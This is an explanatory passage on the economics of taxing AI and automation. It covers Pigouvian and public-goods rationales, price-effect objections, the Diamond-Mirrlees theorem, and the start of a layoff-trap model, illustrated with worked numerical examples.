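# Taxing the output of automated labour: the externality case, the public goods case and the objections

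## Two standard reasons for a tax: pricing a harm and paying for shared services

A tax on automated labour is a charge on firms that use software or machines for work they used to pay people to do. Economists and lawyers debated it for years as the "robot tax", with factory robots in mind, and interest has since shifted to AI and moved from journals into legislatures. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, and that Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to the electricity that data centres use. Neither measure charges a firm for replacing a worker, and a tax that did would be harder to justify than it first looks.

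Economists give two standard reasons for a tax. Some activities harm people who have no say in them, and a tax can make those responsible take that harm into account. Some services are worth having but hard to sell, so the state pays for them with tax money. Governments also tax to move income from richer people to poorer ones, which requires neither a harm nor a service. Supporters of taxing automation use all three reasons, and it matters which one they mean because a tax that suits one purpose can suit another badly.

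### One bookkeeper, one AI service

Suppose a firm replaces a bookkeeper it pays $50,000 a year with an AI service that does the same work for $15,000. The firm saves $35,000 a year.

The state could tax the machine, by taxing either the computing hardware and processing that the service runs on (a compute tax) or the firm's $15,000 bill. It could tax the machine's output, for example by the units of text the model processes (a token tax). It could charge the firm for the job it removed (an automation tax in the strict sense), or it could wait and tax the firm's profit.

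These taxes differ in whether they save the bookkeeper's job. A 20% tax on the extra profit takes $7,000 and leaves the firm $28,000 better off than before, so the firm still cuts the job. A charge on the removed job saves it once the charge passes $35,000 a year. A tax on the AI bill would have to exceed 233% to have the same effect. The firm that sends in the payment does not necessarily end up poorer. If its rivals also drop their bookkeepers, competition may push prices down until customers hold most of the saving, and a tax on the saving then falls partly on them. Economists use the term incidence for who ends up poorer because of a tax. The choice among these tax bases (the things a state taxes) depends on what the tax is for.

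### Pricing a harm

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not agree to it and that the price does not reflect. Pollution is the usual example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes it as a gap between private cost, which the producer pays, and social cost, which is the total. The analysis goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he lists the losses from factory smoke that townspeople bear and nobody charges to the factory: spoiled buildings and vegetables, extra laundry and extra lighting.

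In an invented example, a factory sells metal sheet at $100 a tonne. It is one of many producers, so the price stays at $100 however much it makes. Each tonne costs more to make than the one before, and the smoke from each tonne does $30 of damage to the neighbours.

| Tonne | Factory's cost | Factory's gain at $100 | Harm to neighbours | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | $55 | $30 | $25 |
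| 2 | $55 | $45 | $30 | $15 |
| 3 | $65 | $35 | $30 | $5 |
| 4 | $75 | $25 | $30 | −$5 |
| 5 | $85 | $15 | $30 | −$15 |
| 6 | $95 | $5 | $30 | −$25 |
| 7 | $105 | −$5 | $30 | −$35 |

Without a tax, the factory makes six tonnes and earns $180, but its neighbours lose $180, so the town gains nothing overall. Tonnes four to six each earn the factory less than they cost the neighbours. A tax of $30 a tonne, equal to the harm that one more tonne does, raises the cost of the fourth tonne to $105, so the factory stops at three and the town is $45 better off. This is a Pigouvian tax, and its benefit depends on the rate. At $60 a tonne, even the first tonne would lose money, so the factory would shut and the town would again gain nothing. Faivre and Cen count the difficulty of estimating the harm among the main objections to taxes of this kind.

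The state also collects $90, but raising revenue is not the purpose of the tax. If the factory can buy a filter that removes all the smoke for $10 a tonne, and the state taxes smoke instead of tonnes produced, the factory fits the filter, makes five tonnes and pays no tax. The town's gain rises to $125, so the tax fully achieves its purpose without raising any money. A tax on tonnes would not have led the factory to fit the filter, because it costs a clean factory as much as a dirty one.

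In the bookkeeper example, if layoffs do harm, a corrective tax should fall on layoffs or on something that closely tracks them. A token tax would also fall on a firm that buys the AI service, keeps its staff and gets more done. A corrective tax is meant to reduce the activity it taxes, while a tax meant to raise steady revenue needs a base that does not shrink when people respond to it, so one tax will rarely serve both purposes well.

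Pigou's reasoning also applies to benefits. When an activity benefits outsiders who cannot be made to pay, too little of it happens, and the remedy is a subsidy (he wrote of "bounties"). He gives the example of lamps at the doors of private houses, which also light the street, and regards scientific research as the most important case. An activity can affect outsiders through the public budget too. Borrowing a point from George Bernard Shaw, Pigou argued that the drinks trade should bear the cost of the extra police and prisons it makes necessary. Costs that a private decision puts on the public budget are now called fiscal externalities, and they bear on the question of who loses when a $50,000 wage, and the tax on it, disappears.

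### Bargaining instead of taxing

Ronald Coase thought economists had moved too quickly from finding a harm to taxing it. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) points out that the harm is reciprocal, because stopping a factory's smoke protects its neighbours but hurts the factory. What matters is which loss is larger, and the two sides will find that out themselves if they can bargain freely.

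In the table, the neighbours would pay up to $30 to avoid each tonne. The factory would give up the sixth tonne for anything over $5, the fifth for anything over $15 and the fourth for anything over $25, so all three deals go through. The third tonne is worth $35 to the factory, so bargaining stops at three tonnes, the same level as under the tax. If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory buys permission for tonnes one to three, because each earns it more than $30, but not for the fourth, which earns it only $25. Pollution is three tonnes under either rule, and the law affects only who pays whom.

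In Coase's example, cattle stray onto a farmer's crops, and a third steer destroys $3 worth. If the rancher must pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he need not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, so keeping it means giving up that money. Either way, the steer is worth keeping only if it earns him at least $3. Another of Coase's cases shows that a simple tax can miss a cheaper solution. A field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to farm, and the cattle next door trample $3 of it each year. A rancher who owes damages would pay anything under $3 for the field to lie empty, and the farmer would accept anything over $2, so both gain if the farmer leaves the field unplanted. A rule that made the rancher pay but left no room for that bargain would lead to too much land under crops and too few cattle.

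All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Helbling says it requires clear property rights, low costs of reaching a deal, and no important facts that only one side knows. Coase knew the assumption was unrealistic. He wrote that where smoke reaches many people, government regulation may well do better than private deals, though regulation has its own costs and doing nothing is sometimes best. Medema (2015), a historian of economics, argues that Coase never meant the bargaining result as his main insight and used it mostly to show that the opposing theory was just as fictional.

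The firm and the bookkeeper are unusually well placed to bargain, since they already have a contract and see each other every day. If she could earn $30,000 elsewhere, losing the job costs her $20,000 a year, while keeping her costs the firm $35,000 a year more than the AI service. She would have to work for $15,000 to match the service, and she won't, so no deal saves the job. On Coase's reasoning, this is not a failure of bargaining, because the firm gains more from ending the job than she loses. Taxpayers and the shops where she spent her wages take no part in the bargaining, and any argument that her dismissal is an externality has to rest on harm to people like them or on a reason why her own bargain falls short.

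### Losses that come through prices

Many actions hurt outsiders without giving a reason for a Pigouvian tax. For example, suppose a town has one baker, who sells 100 loaves a day at $4. Flour, fuel and wages come to $3 a loaf, so the shop makes a profit of $100 a day. A new shop opens with a better oven, makes a loaf for $2 and sells it for $2.90. The old baker cannot match that price without losing money on every loaf, and closes.

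The baker loses $100 a day without having agreed to it. But customers save $1.10 on each of 100 loaves, or $110 in total, and the new shop makes a $90 profit. The town as a whole is $100 a day better off, because each loaf now takes $1 less in flour, fuel and labour to make. When smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, by contrast, nobody gains what the neighbours lose.

The baker's loss is a price effect, or pecuniary externality, meaning a loss or gain that reaches others only through changed prices or wages. Jean-Jacques Laffont's definition of an externality in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, quoted in a Cato Institute article, excludes such losses because it covers only effects that do "not work through the price system". Holcombe and Sobel (2001) go further in *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities* and argue that markets cannot work efficiently without pecuniary externalities.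 They add that politicians tend not to distinguish these from other externalities and waste resources trying to prevent them.

If the town treated the old baker's loss like pollution, it would charge the new shop $1 a loaf, the amount the old baker loses. The new shop's cost would rise to $3, and it could no longer undercut the old baker. The old baker would stay in business, and the town would go on spending $3 of resources on a loaf it could have for $2. The town would have given up production efficiency, the state in which it is impossible to make more of one good without making less of another.

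Pigou, the economist most associated with taxing externalities, made this argument against taxing or blocking new machinery. Some towns of his day put off electric lighting until their gasworks had worn out, and canal owners had once objected to railways on the same grounds. Pigou called this reasoning a fallacy. New equipment takes a sale from old equipment only when its owner can charge less than the old equipment's running cost, so the price must fall by at least the old owner's lost margin, and buyers gain at least as much as the old owner loses. In the bakery example, the price falls by $1.10 and the lost margin is $1.

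The argument is sound within its limits, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a dollar lost by the baker matters as much as a dollar saved by a customer, although the loss may ruin the baker while each customer barely notices the saving. The second is that the flour, fuel and labour the baker no longer uses can be put to other uses. If the baker's assistant finds no other work, the town has not saved that labour, because it is left idle. Neither assumption troubled Pigou much when the loser was the owner of a gasworks, but both are harder to accept when the loser is a wage earner.

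Real cases can also mix the two kinds of loss. Faivre and Cen treat rising electricity bills near data centres as an externality, and mention a utility in Ohio that told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. As far as data centres bid up the price of power, that is a price effect, and power producers gain what households lose. But utilities also build capacity for data centres that may end up using less than forecast, and regulators can let the utilities recover the cost from all customers. Households then pay for capacity that somebody else ordered, which is not a price effect. Calling the whole increase an externality obscures this second part, which is the one that needs fixing. Ohio's regulator has addressed it with a rule that large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, used or not, for up to 12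 years.

A wage is also a price, so a bookkeeper who loses hers because someone else now sells bookkeeping for less is much like the bakery case. Faivre and Cen partly accept this. They write that labour substitution "is not itself an externality", but that widespread displacement may produce externalities by devaluing the same skills in many occupations at once, cutting what households can spend, and shrinking the payroll taxes that fund public services. Economists disagree mainly about this second claim.

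### Goods that nobody can be kept out of

The other standard reason for a tax is to pay for services that markets supply badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the two tests economists use to identify them. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out people who have not paid. Rice is both. Fish in the open sea are rival but not easily excludable, while a film in a half-empty cinema is excludable but not rival. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. National defence, for example, covers a newcomer at no loss to anyone else, and an army cannot protect a country while leaving out a household that did not contribute.

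The difficulty with selling such a thing is free riding. People who would get the benefit anyway have a reason to let others pay. In a common laboratory version, ten people receive €10 each and choose how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all ten put in everything, each goes home with €20, but someone who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Each euro a player puts in returns only 20 cents to that player, so perfectly selfish players would all give nothing. Real players' total contributions typically come to between 40% and 60% of the ideal, and they fall as the game repeats. Private giving therefore pays for some public goods, but not enough of them.

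In the 1950s, Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a shared service is enough. Each person buys bread until another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. A streetlight serves everyone on the street at once, so its cost should be compared with what they would all pay together. Suppose three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cara, share a dark lane, and an extra hour of light each night costs $12 a month.

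| Hour of light | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben | Worth to Cara | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10 | $8 | $6 | $24 |
| 2nd | $8 | $6 | $4 | $18 |
| 3rd | $6 | $4 | $2 | $12 |
| 4th | $4 | $2 | $0 | $6 |

No hour of light is worth $12 to any one of them, so a company selling it by the hour to individuals would sell none. Together they should buy three hours, because the third is worth exactly its cost to the group and the fourth is worth only half its cost. This follows Samuelson's condition, which is to supply a good until everyone's combined willingness to pay for one more unit equals its cost. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, derives the same rule for two flatmates deciding how large a flat to share.

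Three hours cost $36, and Samuelson's condition does not determine who pays. The neighbours could split the bill at $12 each, which leaves Ann $12 ahead, Ben $6 ahead and Cara no better off than with no light. Or each could pay, for every hour, what the last hour is worth to them. Ann would pay $6 an hour, Ben $4 and Cara $2, for totals of $18, $12 and $6, and everyone would be $6 ahead. Economists call these personal prices Lindahl taxes. They look fair, but they give people a reason to lie. If Cara claims that light is worth nothing to her, the other two still find two hours worth buying, and she gets $10 of light for free instead of a $6 gain. If Ann and Ben make the same claim, the lane gets no light. Governments mostly use general taxes instead, at rates that have little to do with how much anyone values the streetlights.

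### Fire, schools and hospitals

People who want to tax automation often point to services the money would pay for, such as schools, fire protection and health care. None of these is a pure public good. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, claims more broadly that no real service fits the strict definition. Its example is a fire station, which serves the whole town but protects the house next door better than the house at the far end.

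Firefighting can be sold house by house. On 29 September 2010, Gene Cranick's home in rural Obion County, Tennessee, caught fire. The county had no fire service, but the nearby city of South Fulton covered rural households for $75 a year. Cranick, by his own account, had forgotten to pay. According to MSNBC's *No pay, no spray* (2010), he offered on the phone to pay whatever it took, but was refused. The family lost everything in the house, along with three dogs and a cat. Firefighters came only to protect the neighbouring property, whose owner had paid. City officials stood by the decision (Hatton, 2010, *Authorities Stand By Decision to Allow House to Burn*).

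A fire department can exclude people who haven't paid, as South Fulton did while its crew stood at the fence. The mayor, David Crocker, said the city didn't take money at the scene because the only people who would pay would be those whose homes were already on fire. He was describing an insurance problem. A fire department costs nearly the same whether or not anything burns that week, and small fees from the many houses that never burn pay for it. If people could wait until they saw smoke to pay, the department would lose those fees.

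A town can deal with non-subscribers without letting their houses burn. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Fire Service in Tennessee* describes a fire utility district in Blount County that charges $110 a year and bills anyone who has not subscribed $2,200 a call, plus $1,100 an hour after the second hour. The basic bill equals twenty years of fees, which gives residents a good reason to subscribe. After a second house burned in 2011, South Fulton also began putting out non-subscribers' fires and billing them. Still, of the 731 fire departments the commission counted in Tennessee, only 21 run mainly on fees, while 402 run mainly on taxes and 183 mainly on donations.

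Firefighting is partly a public good because fire spreads. Dousing the Cranicks' house at the start would also have protected the neighbour, who could not have been excluded from that benefit. Instead, the crew let the fire grow and ended up guarding the fence line against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists fire protection among local public goods. That seems right for keeping a fire from crossing a street, but saving one particular house is closer to a subscription service.

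Schooling fits the definition less well. A seat in a classroom is rival, since a teacher with forty pupils has less time for each than a teacher with twenty, and private schools turn away families who do not pay. Milton Friedman was generally sceptical of big government, but in *The Role of Government in Education* (1955) he gives two reasons for the state to intervene. Schooling benefits other people who cannot be charged for those gains, and there is a paternalistic concern for children, who are not yet in a position to choose for themselves. Only the gains to others behave like a public good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an engineering degree is a private good, but everyone benefits from living among educated people, including those who never studied, and nobody can be excluded from that benefit.

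Most medical care is rival and excludable as well. An hour a surgeon spends with one patient is unavailable to others, and hospitals can turn people away. Infectious disease is the big exception, because a vaccinated person also protects the people they would otherwise have infected. For other care, the usual argument for public funding is that private insurance fails, much as Crocker described. If five people in every hundred need a $20,000 operation each year, a premium of $1,000 from everyone covers it. If people can sign up after the diagnosis, only those five do, the premium rises to $20,000, and the scheme no longer spreads the risk. A milder version of this happens when people have a good idea of how healthy they are and the healthiest don't buy insurance. Insurers also face what Helbling calls moral hazard, where insured people run up costs that the insurer cannot trace to their choices.

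Another argument for public funding is fairness, the view that a child's schooling or a sick person's treatment should not depend on family income. The economist Richard Musgrave used the term "merit goods" for services that governments supply on grounds other than those of public goods. *Merit Goods* (Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) gives free school lunches and subsidised low-cost housing as examples. Much of what a modern state spends on schools and hospitals is at least partly spending on merit goods. That money may be very well spent, but calling these services public goods is the wrong way to defend it.

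The externality argument for subsidising schools does not by itself justify a tax on AI. Suppose a year of schooling brings $3,000 of benefit to people other than the pupil. Pigou's reasoning then supports a subsidy of $3,000 for each year of school, because schooling is the activity with the unpriced effect, but it does not identify what to tax. The money could come from wages, sales, land or the $35,000 that a firm saves by replacing its bookkeeper with an AI service. The school benefits equally from each source, but the choice affects who ends up poorer and what people do to avoid paying. Justifying a tax on the AI service requires another premise about that service. One possibility is that replacing the bookkeeper removes revenue that was paying the teachers. Another is that the firm now gains more than before from educated workers, courts and roads and should pay accordingly, which supporters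 of the benefit principle would have to show.

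## The case against: a lost job is a price effect, and taxing production wastes output

Economists who oppose a tax on automation rarely deny that displaced workers lose money. They argue that the loss reaches workers through a price and so doesn't justify a Pigouvian tax. If a government still wants to help these workers, they add, it should raise the money in a way that doesn't affect firms' choice of machines.

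Both points came up in a dispute that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates started in 2017. He told the news site Quartz that a factory worker who does $50,000 of work pays tax on that income, and that if a robot takes over, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, answered "why robots?" in an interview for Marketplace's *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense* (2017), and mentioned the secretaries displaced by word processors. The dispute resumed in August 2026. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, the computer scientist Etzioni (2026) agreed that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base,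 but argued that two of Gates's three remedies would fail.

### Counting who gains and who loses

The bookkeeper who moves to a $30,000 job loses $20,000 a year and her old firm saves $35,000, so together they are $15,000 ahead. Counting work instead of money gives the same gain. The firm still gets its books done, the AI service uses $15,000 worth of hardware, electricity and engineers' time, and the bookkeeper does $30,000 worth of work for somebody else.

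Automation on a larger scale also lowers the pay of people who keep their jobs. Suppose a city has 100 bookkeepers on $50,000 each, and AI can handle the accounts of 40 firms but not the messier accounts of the other 60. The 40 people who lose their jobs compete for the remaining 60, which pushes bookkeeping pay down to the $30,000 they could earn in their next best work.

| Group | Change per year |
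|---|---|
| 40 bookkeepers who move to other work | −$800,000 |
| 60 bookkeepers who stay, on lower pay | −$1,200,000 |
| 40 firms that switch to AI | +$1,400,000 |
| 60 firms that keep a bookkeeper | +$1,200,000 |
| City as a whole | +$600,000 |

The bookkeepers lose $2 million in total, and most of that loss falls on those who kept their jobs. But the 60 firms that still employ a bookkeeper save exactly what those bookkeepers lose, and the 40 firms that switched gain $600,000 more than their former staff lose. If competition then pushes the firms' prices down, customers get the gains instead and the total stays the same.

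Replacing a worker differs from emitting smoke because the worker's wage enters the firm's decision. A factory pays nothing for the damage its smoke does, but a firm pays for a bookkeeper's time, and she can offer it for less, down to what she could earn elsewhere. If her next best job paid only $10,000, she would rather keep the books for $14,000 than leave, and the firm would rather keep her than pay $15,000 for the AI service. Where wages move freely, firms replace people only when the switch adds to total output. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, an article on a libertarian website, traces the distinction between the two kinds of loss back to the economist Jacob Viner.

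The result depends on the $30,000 job. If the bookkeeper never works again, she loses $50,000 while the firm gains $35,000, so together they are $15,000 worse off, before counting whatever her free time is worth to her. To break even, she needs a new job worth $15,000, the cost of the AI service. If wages could move freely, she would offer to do her old job for less than the AI service costs before accepting a job worth less than that. A minimum wage, or an employer who won't hire at a cut rate, may prevent this.

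### Tractors, imports and rivals

Suppose the 40 firms had instead sent their accounts to an office overseas for $15,000 each, or to a start-up in the next town that charged the same price because its human bookkeepers were cleverer. Every number in the table would stay the same. So if the bookkeepers' loss justifies a tax on AI, it also justifies a tax on imports and on successful competitors.

Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, based part of his reply to Gates on this parallel. Trade economists often compare opening a border to acquiring a technology that turns one good into another, and argue that nobody who welcomes the technology should object to the trade. Summers reversed the comparison and called a robot tax "protectionism against progress". Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think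 tank, wrote in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) that governments did not tax tractors for being more efficient than horses, or computers for being more efficient than typewriters.

If the parallel holds, a consistent government would treat a job lost to a machine, an importer or a rival the same way. The parallel doesn't determine what that treatment should be. Someone who thinks import competition ruined towns that deserved protection can accept it and ask for both tariffs and robot taxes.

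### Why a tax on machines is a poor way to help workers

Even if the bookkeepers' loss is not an externality, a state might want to tax AI to move income to them. The standard reply is a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971 in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*. They assume that the government cannot charge or pay each person a fixed sum suited to their circumstances, so it has to tax goods and work, which discourages buying and working. They proved that, under certain conditions, a government that sets these taxes as well as it can should still want production to be efficient. It should therefore not tax machines to prop up wages, even though adding another distortion can sometimes help when some distortion is unavoidable.

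The argument for keeping production efficient is a proof by contradiction. Households care about the prices they pay and the wages they take home, and the government can set both through taxes without changing the prices that firms charge one another. Suppose the best arrangement the government could find left production inefficient, so that the economy could make more from the same work and materials. The government could then slightly lower the price of something that households buy but never sell, such as electricity, or make a small cash payment to everybody. Somebody would gain and nobody would lose, and firms could meet the small shift in demand because production had slack. The original arrangement was therefore not the best one.

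Taxes on what firms buy from each other make production inefficient in this way, so the best tax system doesn't include them. For example, a company might run data centres and sell computing to a firm that prepares tax returns for households. Each return takes $20 of computing and $20 of a clerk's time with AI, or $45 of clerks' time without it. Competition keeps prices at cost, so a return sells for $40.

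Now the state puts a 50% tax on computing. The AI method costs $50 a return, so the firm goes back to clerks and charges $45. The treasury collects nothing, and every return uses $5 more of people's time than necessary. If the state instead taxes each return sold at $5, households pay the same $45, the firm keeps the cheaper method, and the treasury gets $5 a return. Suppose households buy 1,000 returns at $40 and 900 at $45. Either tax reduces sales by 100 returns, but the sales tax raises $4,500, while the computing tax uses up $4,500 of clerks' time that could have produced something else.

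A lower tax does less harm. At 20%, the AI method costs $44, the firm keeps using it, and the tax works like a $4 charge on the finished return. But across an economy of many firms, a tax at any rate will lead some to switch to the more wasteful method.

In Diamond and Mirrlees's framework, a state that wants clerks to have more money can top up their pay directly and still have the returns prepared the cheap way. This applies even if, as a supporter might argue, the purpose of the tax is to put clerks back to work. The economist Lee Lockwood applies the same logic to AI in a New York Times piece excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI*. Lockwood argues that the state may tax somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter, but should not tax a company that uses it to build an advertising campaign.

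### What the theorem takes for granted

Most arguments for taxing automation deny one of the theorem's conditions, so the conditions deserve as much attention as the result.

Diamond and Mirrlees's argument against taxing production assumes that firms take market prices as given and that pure profit either does not exist or goes to the state. They call the absence of profit a critical assumption. Suppose the data-centre company has no close rivals and spends only $8 to provide the computing it sells for $20. Under the 50% tax, it might cut its price to keep the customer. The tax would then come out of its profit without changing how anyone prepares a tax return. A tax on the profit itself would do this more cleanly, but if the company can book its profit in a low-tax country, a tax on computing may be the best substitute available.

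The theorem also requires the state to be able to tax every kind of transaction between households and firms at whatever rate it chooses. This includes work, so the state would need a separate rate for each kind of work, low or negative for bookkeepers and higher for software engineers. Real income taxes treat $30,000 earned from bookkeeping the same as $30,000 earned from bartending, and the models that do recommend a robot tax depend on this limitation. *Optimal Inefficient Production* (Jacobs, 2015) allows people to differ in what they are good at producing and finds that the theorem generally fails. In that model, the state should tax a good more heavily if high-ability people have a comparative advantage in making it.

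The theorem has two further conditions that matter for jobs. The first is that producers do not harm households directly, as they do when they emit smoke. The theorem is therefore no argument against taxing smoke, and it cannot show whether layoffs resemble smoke. Opponents of the tax need to show that they don't, using the price-effect argument, before they can use the theorem. The second condition is that all markets clear, including the labour market, so everyone in the model who looks for work at the going wage finds it.

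Some complications weaken the case for production efficiency less. Diamond and Mirrlees considered households that can save but not borrow and expected it to remain desirable, although the best tax rates would change. They also extended the result to trade, concluding that a country that cannot influence world prices should put no tariff on business inputs and should tax imported consumer goods at the same rate as domestic ones. This gives Summers's comparison between machines and imports a formal basis.

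### The critics' further reasons

Summers imagined that 50 people could build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building them. Without it, society could enjoy the extra output and use taxes and transfers to protect those who lose their jobs. If the builders came from among the 100, the same goods would still be made with half the labour even if the other 50 never worked again. There would be enough to keep everybody as well off as before, though those 50 would depend entirely on transfers for their share.

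He also doubted that anyone could separate the technology such a tax should cover from the technology it should not. Airport check-in kiosks and mobile banking save labour too, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. Because rivals copy good ideas, innovators keep only a small part of the benefit, so he saw as much reason to subsidise new equipment as to tax it. A tax in one country might also send production abroad instead of creating jobs at home.

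People with quite different politics raised similar doubts. Merler, in *Taxing Robots?*, a review of the 2017 debate for the think tank Bruegel, reports that the economist Tyler Cowen expected some employers to replace robots with natural resources, for example by paying the energy costs of moving work overseas and shipping the output back. Yanis Varoufakis, the left-wing former finance minister of Greece, thought producers would avoid a robot tax by building AI into other machinery. He preferred to give the public a stake in all companies and pay everyone a dividend from it.

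Atkinson's report for ITIF goes further than the theorem. He argues that firms capture only about half of the total return on new equipment, because workers carry what they learn to their next employer and other firms copy what works. He therefore wants the tax code to favour machinery, with immediate write-offs for equipment and a tax credit for investment. Diamond and Mirrlees's result does not support such a subsidy unless the spillovers are real, and ITIF, a think tank that campaigns for investment incentives, has a reason to read the evidence generously. Atkinson mentions that later work criticised an early study co-written by Summers, one of those behind the claim.

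Atkinson's account of wages creates a problem for his own side. He argues that automation won't push pay down because wages are "sticky", held up by minimum wages, contracts and employers' need for goodwill. But the price-effect argument assumes that a bookkeeper can undercut the machine by accepting lower pay. If her wage cannot fall, a firm may replace her even when her time has no better use. Atkinson expects spending and central-bank policy to bring her back into work, and his case depends more on that claim than it would if wages could adjust.

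The argument moved from robots to computing in 2026, when Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, applied the theorem to a compute tax. Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that computing is becoming an input to drug discovery, fraud detection, logistics and much else, so taxing it raises costs in all of them. He compares this to tariffs, and says that a 10% tariff on car parts can grow into a 30% effective tax on the finished car. But a 10% tax charged once on an input adds at most 10% to the cost of the product, and usually less. To reach 30%, the state would have to charge the tariff on the same parts more than once, or the tax would have to be measured against only part of the car's value. Costs do build up if the state taxes the same computing at several stages, as a token tax might when one AI service calls on another.

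Albrecht adds that data centres are capital, and capital can move. If investors can earn their usual return abroad, a tax leads them to build less at home until the remaining data centres earn enough to cover it. Workers then have fewer tools and lower wages. The prediction of lower wages rests on the assumption that the tools make workers more productive. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics will undermine this assumption. According to TaxProf Blog, Albrecht replies that it holds as long as robots have not completely taken over.

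He is more cautious about externalities than his title suggests. He writes that computing may bring unpriced benefits, since chip makers learn by producing and cheaper chips help later users, but that Nvidia may keep almost all of the gains. He also distrusts arguments that let either side assert whatever externality it likes. He concedes that the present tax code penalises employers for using people instead of machines, and would correct that first.

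The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, contrasts computing with cigarettes and carbon, which governments tax because they want less of them. Its *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the cost of discouraging AI across the board would far exceed the benefit, but offers no estimate of either. Its stronger argument is that a compute tax falls as heavily on AI that translates a document or helps design a drug as on AI that replaces a clerk. Both the foundation and Albrecht quote Lockwood and his co-author Anton Korinek, who compare a tax on computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. However, Brookings' *Future tax policy*, a summary of Lockwood and Korinek's work, also warns that AI threatens the revenue from taxes on labour.

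### Paying the losers another way

Summers agreed with Gates that the problem was serious. He proposed reforming education and retraining, subsidizing wages for the hardest-hit groups, spending on infrastructure and possibly employing people directly in the public sector. Noah Smith, another economist in Merler's review, suggested cutting payroll taxes, which fall most heavily on low earners, and spreading income from capital more widely.

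The transfers needed to compensate displaced workers are easy to underestimate. In the city of 100 bookkeepers, firms gain $2.6 million and bookkeepers lose $2 million, so the firms could compensate the bookkeepers in full and still come out ahead. A 20% tax on the firms' gains would raise $520,000, about a quarter of the bookkeepers' losses. Full compensation would take 77% of the gains and leave a firm that switched to AI about $8,000 of its $35,000 saving, which might not be enough to justify switching. The efficiency argument shows that compensation is possible, but a government has to choose to pay it, and a bookkeeper who doubts that it will has a reason to prefer a tax that protects her job.

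Price effects can reduce total output. If people cannot insure themselves against their skills losing value, or borrow while they retrain, firms can automate too much even though every loss comes through wages. The objection also assumes that the money firms save returns as spending. Atkinson argues that it does, because lower prices, higher wages and higher profits are all spent or invested, which creates jobs. But the city's bookkeepers used to spend much of their lost $2 million in local shops. If the owners who gained it put the money aside and nobody borrows it, the shops lose sales that no one replaces.

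## The case that layoffs cost other firms their customers

The objection to taxing automation assumes that the money firms save on wages comes back as spending. If it does not, even the firms that lay off workers can lose sales, because wage earners are their customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a formal case for a Pigouvian tax on this basis. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings on wages but shares the lost sales with its rivals. Competing firms therefore automate more than is good for their own profits, even when they all foresee this. Because the harm falls on other firms, the case for the tax holds even for a government that cares only about profits.

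Economists have long studied the link between one firm's payroll and another firm's sales. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan raised it in 1943, and Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a model of it in 1989 to explain why a poor country can fail to industrialise. A new factory pays good wages, and its workers spend most of them on other firms' goods. A factory that opens alone may therefore lose money, even if many factories opening together would all profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their mechanism the mirror image, because layoffs that are profitable for each firm separately can reduce profits for all of them together. Seth Benzell and colleagues had argued in 2015 that automation can make people poorer by reducing workers' purchasing power, but in their model this happens as capital builds up over generations, whereas the layoff trap needs only one period and several rival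 firms.

### What a firm counts and what it leaves out

In the model, identical firms sell the same product in one market, and each chooses what share of its jobs to automate with AI. A worker and an AI system produce the same amount, so automation changes a firm's costs but not its output. Each firm starts with the jobs that are easiest to automate. Workers who lose their jobs recover part of their pay through new work or transfers, and the share they recover is called the income replacement rate. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the sector's product, and in the basic version the firms' owners spend nothing on it.

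Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with values that happen to match the bookkeeper's firm, with its $50,000 wage and $15,000 AI service.

| Symbol | Meaning | In units of the wage | On a $50,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Wage | 1 | $50,000 |
| c | Cost of AI for the same job | 0.3 | $15,000 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated job | 0.7 | $35,000 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend in the sector | 0.5 | |
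| η | Income replacement rate | 0.3 | |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sector sales lost per automated job | 0.35 | $17,500 |
| k | Cost of integrating AI into the hardest job | 1 | $50,000 |
| N | Number of firms | 7 | |

The displaced worker recovers $15,000 of her $50,000 income, so her income falls by $35,000. She used to spend half of that $35,000 in the sector, so the sector loses $17,500 in spending.

Write a for the share of its jobs that one firm automates and ā for the average share across all firms. The firm's profit per job is then

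base profit + s·a − ℓ·ā − ½·k·a²

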